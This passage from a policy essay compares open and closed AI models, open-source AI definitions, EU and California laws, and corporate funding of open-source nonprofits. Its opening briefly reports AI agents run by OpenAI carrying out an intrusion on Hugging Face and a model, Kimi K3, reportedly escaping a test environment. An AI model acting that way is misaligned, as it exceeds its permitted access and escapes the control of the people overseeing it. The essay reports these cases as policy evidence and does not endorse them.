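Keeping the weights secret did not prevent this. Secrecy lets a company monitor its customers and cut them off, but here OpenAI was running the models itself. Open-source organisations can fairly cite the case when lawmakers assume a closed model is under control. The case also falls outside the marginal-risk method, which covers only deliberate misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

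The case does not show that open models are safer. An open model could also escape a test environment, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly did, and it might be running on many more people's computers.

The evidence about defence is more favourable to open models. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios. At one minute per event, an analyst would have needed about seven working weeks to read them. Hugging Face's staff could do the work quickly because they had an open-weight model on their own machines when a closed model's safety filters blocked their requests.

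A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. To compare open and closed models properly, researchers would need to know how many tests of closed models end without an escape, how many attackers use open weights, and how many defenders closed providers turn away. California's new incident reports will provide only a little of this information, because developers usually don't have to report an escape that hurts nobody.

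## Disagreements among open-source organisations and the question of funding

Better evidence about attacks and escapes might settle some of the arguments over open weights, but open-source organisations would still disagree with one another. They disagree about which models should count as open source, and the definition determines who benefits when a law exempts open-source models. Several free-software groups also want tougher rules for AI companies than Mozilla does. Critics of open AI and critics of closed AI accuse each other of speaking for companies that stand to profit.

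### Which models would qualify

In their 2024 letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face asked for a broad legal definition of open-source AI on the grounds that developers often add legal or technical limits to keep the use of their work legal and safe. The definition that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released two months later doesn't allow such limits in a licence. Mozilla endorsed that definition too, as did the software company SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). Mozilla may have wanted a strict standard for the label and a looser one for legal protection, which would be coherent, but the letter doesn't set out that position.

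The term "open source AI" matters more in the EU, where the AI Act's exemption depends on it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) staff member who had worked on that exemption wrote in the OSI's forum that "nobody knew what Open Source AI meant" at the time.

In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to settle the question, in a letter that the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025). They complained that Meta forbids people to train other AI systems with Llama, and that several large companies call their models open source while withholding code and information about the training data. They argued that small firms building on such models cannot assess the risks of bias or copyright infringement, and so cannot be confident of obeying the Act. The Commission's guidelines three months later gave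 the lawmakers what they wanted on licences but much less on disclosure.

Other EU laws use different tests. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, the Cyber Resilience Act and the product liability directive both refer to openly shared source code. A company that publishes its weights but keeps its training code secret could therefore qualify under the AI Act and fail under the other two laws.

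The strictest standard comes from the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a US charity that Richard Stallman founded in 1985 to campaign for software that its users control. In slides for FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers, the FSF wrote that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The table applies four standards to five releases, assuming that none of the models poses a systemic risk.

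| Release | Broad definition (2024 letter) | Commission's guidelines | OSI's definition | FSF's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, whose licence restricts very large companies | Probably | No | No | No |
| BLOOM, whose licence bans certain harmful uses | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Weights under Apache 2.0, with secret code and data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Medical model with public code and fully described but private patient data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
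| OLMo 2, with public code and data | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, since much of the data is copyrighted web text |

A broad definition mainly helps companies, since they publish the most widely used open models. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's survey have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), so about half might pass a test based only on the licence. Probably none would meet the OSI's full definition, since Mozilla found no data recipe in any of the sixteen notable releases it examined. A strict exemption would cover a few well-documented projects such as OLMo, whose developers have already done most of the work it would spare them.

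The FSF and the OSI disagree about the medical model. The OSI accepts a full description in place of data that the developer is not allowed to share. The FSF would call the model nonfree, but says in a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025) that using it "could be ethically excusable" if it helps with a vital job such as diagnosing disease. Even then, the FSF wants all the software to be free and the model to come in a form that people can retrain.

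In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objected that the OSI's definition doesn't let the public reproduce a model. He attributed this to the OSI's decision not to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, and planned to run for its board on the single issue of downgrading the text to recommendations. He didn't claim to know the right standard for training data, and expected finding one to take at least a decade. Legislators drafting an exemption can't wait that long. Small models can meet a stricter standard, though. EleutherAI and its partners have trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, using only public-domain and openly licensed text.

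### Degrees of openness

The Linux Foundation takes a more pragmatic approach. Its Model Openness Framework, published in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the weights, the architecture and documentation. The middle class adds code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data. Every class requires open licences, so Llama wouldn't qualify for any of them. A model with openly licensed weights could qualify for the lowest class even if its training data were secret.

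Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy specialists. The framework treats openness as a matter of degree. A developer may publish weights without data, or code with little information about testing, and the framework offers terms for describing each combination without treating any of them as the correct one. The G7's Vision on AI Openness takes a similar approach.

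A gradient of openness is useful for describing models, but a legal duty, such as having a representative in the EU, either applies to a volunteer group in Canada or doesn't. Lawmakers could still use the frameworks if they tied each duty to the published material that makes it unnecessary. A developer who published full test results wouldn't have to file them with a regulator, and one who published the training data wouldn't have to summarise it. Officials would then rarely have to decide whether a whole model was open source. A company with a partly open model would also have a reason to publish one more component, whereas an all-or-nothing test gives it a reason only if it is willing to publish everything.

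Mozilla also argues in its framework that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the risk depends on the system around it, including safeguards and moderation. Like the Linux Foundation's argument about harnesses, this applies to a business but not to an attacker, who chooses the surrounding system.

### Free-software groups and regulation

The free-software movement is older than the term "open source" and treats users' control over software as an ethical matter. It sees different dangers in AI from those that frontier laws address. In *Your digital life isn't yours*, an article for the FSF, Self (2025) warns of secret systems that decide who gets a loan or a home, and of power concentrated in a few technology companies. He does not discuss attackers who use published weights to cause mass deaths.

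In April 2026 the FSF called "Responsible AI" licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. These licences ban listed uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. The FSF objected that they do not require developers to provide what users need to control a model, such as its training inputs, settings and source code. It would rather fight injustice through public support for free tools and through copyleft licences, which require people who share modified versions to keep them free. *Free Software and AI openness* (2024), from the separate charity Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), raises the more practical concern that developers may be unable to combine works legally if every licence adds its own limits.

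Mozilla and its partners had defended such limits in 2024. The FSF is probably right that these limits do little against a police force or a criminal determined to ignore them, but its own remedies wouldn't stop such users either. Legislators would have to prohibit any uses that are dangerous enough to forbid.

The FSF also wants companies to publish far more than they do. In March 2026 it urged Anthropic, and other developers that train on large collections of internet text, to release their trained models, training settings and source code under a free licence, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026). If Anthropic agreed, anyone could download a frontier model that now stays on the company's servers. Although the FSF is a severe critic of AI companies, it would not support a ban on releasing models.

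The Software Freedom Conservancy, where Kühn works, has supported an AI law. Kühn denied that California's SB 1000 conflicted with open-source licences. He also called the underlying AI Transparency Act a good law on balance, and said he wanted the kind of disclosure it requires from every such system. The Conservancy gave its supporters a model letter to send to Senator Becker, Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), which found "no fatal flaws" in the bill for open source. WITNESS, the video-evidence group, told Becker that the Conservancy's analysis was persuasive and that it wanted legislators to rely on it. Becker still dropped the disputed licence terms.

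In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act that a coalition of Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future had tried to change. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) welcomed it, praising its exemptions for nonprofits and small free-software projects (FSFE, 2023). The FSFE's policy consultant, Alexander Sander, said that developers need protection but that those who "significantly benefit on the market" from free software must also be responsible. The coalition wanted to protect open publication of models by anyone, while the FSFE cared more about who made money from them.

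Two years later, European chief executives asked the Commission to pause the Act for at least two years. The FSFE opposed the pause in its podcast episode *SFP#36*, explaining that it had worked for the exemption to protect individual developers and their communities, so that a small project would not have to carry duties for a large company that used its code. Despite its earlier campaign for the exemption, Open Future joined consumer groups and digital rights organisations in signing the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories complained that industry had heavily influenced both the technical standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models. The rules for those models took effect on time in August 2025, but the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

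None of these free-software groups is known to have supported banning the release of dangerous model weights or giving governments the power to block releases. They want disclosure, and they want companies to be accountable for the free software they profit from.

### Who pays

The OSI names its corporate sponsors. Its August 2026 newsletter carried news from Automattic, GitHub, Google and Microsoft under the heading "News from sponsors", and thanked Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for new or renewed support. The sponsors' items included the July letter hosted by Microsoft, which opposes restrictions on open weights. In the same newsletter, O'Brien promised members that the OSI would keep fighting to defend open source.

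Microsoft, Google, Meta and Intel have all belonged to the Linux Foundation's top tier of paying members, who can appoint directors. Most of Mozilla's income has long come from search companies, above all Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. The first co-chairs of the AI Alliance's advocacy association came from IBM and Meta. When EleutherAI became a nonprofit in 2023, Hugging Face was one of its backers, and both signed the letter on SB 1047 a year later.

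The FSF and the FSFE appeal to individual members and donors, and the Conservancy runs similar campaigns. All three have been among the sharpest critics of AI companies. This pattern is consistent with money influencing positions, but also with donors choosing groups they already agree with.

Schneier wrote that the OSI seemed to have been "co-opted by industry players" that wanted both secrecy and the open-source label. Kühn similarly objected that the drafting process gave too much influence to companies that would profit from having their systems declared open source. He noted that GitHub had been the "Thought Leader" for the OSI's first study of AI.

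The finished definition is mixed evidence of sponsor influence. Microsoft owns GitHub and sponsors the OSI, yet its Phi-2 model failed when volunteers tested models against the definition. Phi-2 would presumably have passed if the definition had been written to please sponsors. But the definition does not require developers to publish their training data, which benefits companies as well as hospitals and researchers who could not legally publish theirs.

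### What each side stands to gain

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argued that everyone speaking out against the proposed restrictions had a business interest in preventing them. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic turn to their own chips. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, gets more control and lower prices from open models. Its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" that Chinese models could apply. Forlini suspected that OpenAI was more worried about officials deciding which models a company may offer.

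Defenders of open models reply that restrictions protect closed laboratories from competition. Some figures from Mozilla, which the Open Source Initiative cites, give an idea of the money involved. Open models handle 20 per cent of usage, measured in tokens, but earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. Closed models earn the other 96 per cent from 80 per cent of the tokens, so their revenue per token is about six times as high:

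(96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6

If a ban moved all users of open models to closed ones at current prices, closed providers would add 20 × 1.2 = 24 units to the 96 they already earn, an increase of a quarter. The real gain would be smaller, because many customers wouldn't pay six times as much, and a ban on Chinese models alone would leave other open models available. Closed providers would still gain a good deal from rules that removed open competitors.

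Companies that sell closed models haven't consistently supported rules that burden their open rivals more. Google and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, although its release ban would have been harder on open rivals than on them. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it later endorsed SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on large companies. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, according to Forlini. But he disputed the July letter's claim about security and thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders.

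The counter-charge is stronger on distillation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A crackdown would protect Anthropic's sales whether or not it helped national security. Willison also describes a letter in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Slowing frontier development would hold back the leading laboratories first, though it might also give them longer to profit from their lead.

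### Did the nonprofits follow their funders?

If money decided what the nonprofits said, their positions should track those of the companies that pay them.

| Organisation | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Opposed | No known position | Among the first 25 signatories |
| EleutherAI | Asked for major changes | No known position | Signed later |
| Linux Foundation | No known position | No known position | Among the first 25 signatories |
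| Open Source Initiative | No known position | No known position | Did not sign, but argued against restrictions |
| AI Alliance | Opposed | No known position | IBM and Meta, its leading members, signed |
| Google | Opposed | Its trade association CCIA opposed | Signed days later |
| Meta | Opposed | Its trade association CCIA opposed | Among the first 25 signatories |

*Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (Local News Matters, 2024) reported that much of the technology industry fought SB 1047. Mozilla took the same side as Google, whose payments it depends on. EleutherAI and its backer Hugging Face requested the same changes in a joint letter. These overlaps are the strongest evidence that funders influence the two nonprofits' positions, although the bill's release ban also threatened things the nonprofits care about for their own reasons.

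No major open-source nonprofit joined the business associations that opposed SB 53, a small divergence between the two groups. But a nonprofit does not harm its funders by staying out of a dispute, so public support for the bill would have been much better evidence of independence.

The first version of the 2026 letter had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla signed before Google, its main source of income. Google and Amazon had both joined by the time Defense One published *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026). According to Microsoft, the final list had more than 270 names. The OSI did not sign, although its sponsors Microsoft, Google and Amazon did. Its own essay made much the same case as the letter, so its position differed little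 from theirs.

Three cases cannot establish whether funding changed anyone's mind. A nonprofit that chose at random whether to support or oppose each measure would still have a one-in-eight chance of agreeing with a given company on all three. Large funders also disagree with one another, at least initially, so a nonprofit with many of them will usually agree with one or more. Even when a nonprofit agrees with a funder, it may have held its position before the funding began. The OSI was defending open source in 1998, when Microsoft was its best-known opponent, and Microsoft may sponsor the OSI now because its own business has changed.

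Outsiders also can't see what funders ask for in private, or which statements a nonprofit decides not to make. A better test of funders' influence would be how nonprofits respond to a rule that helped open projects but burdened the companies that fund them. For example, an exemption only for models that meet the OSI's full definition would leave Meta, Microsoft and Google to document most of their open-weight models in full. The OSI published the European lawmakers' letter asking for something close to this. The Linux Foundation has no known position on it.
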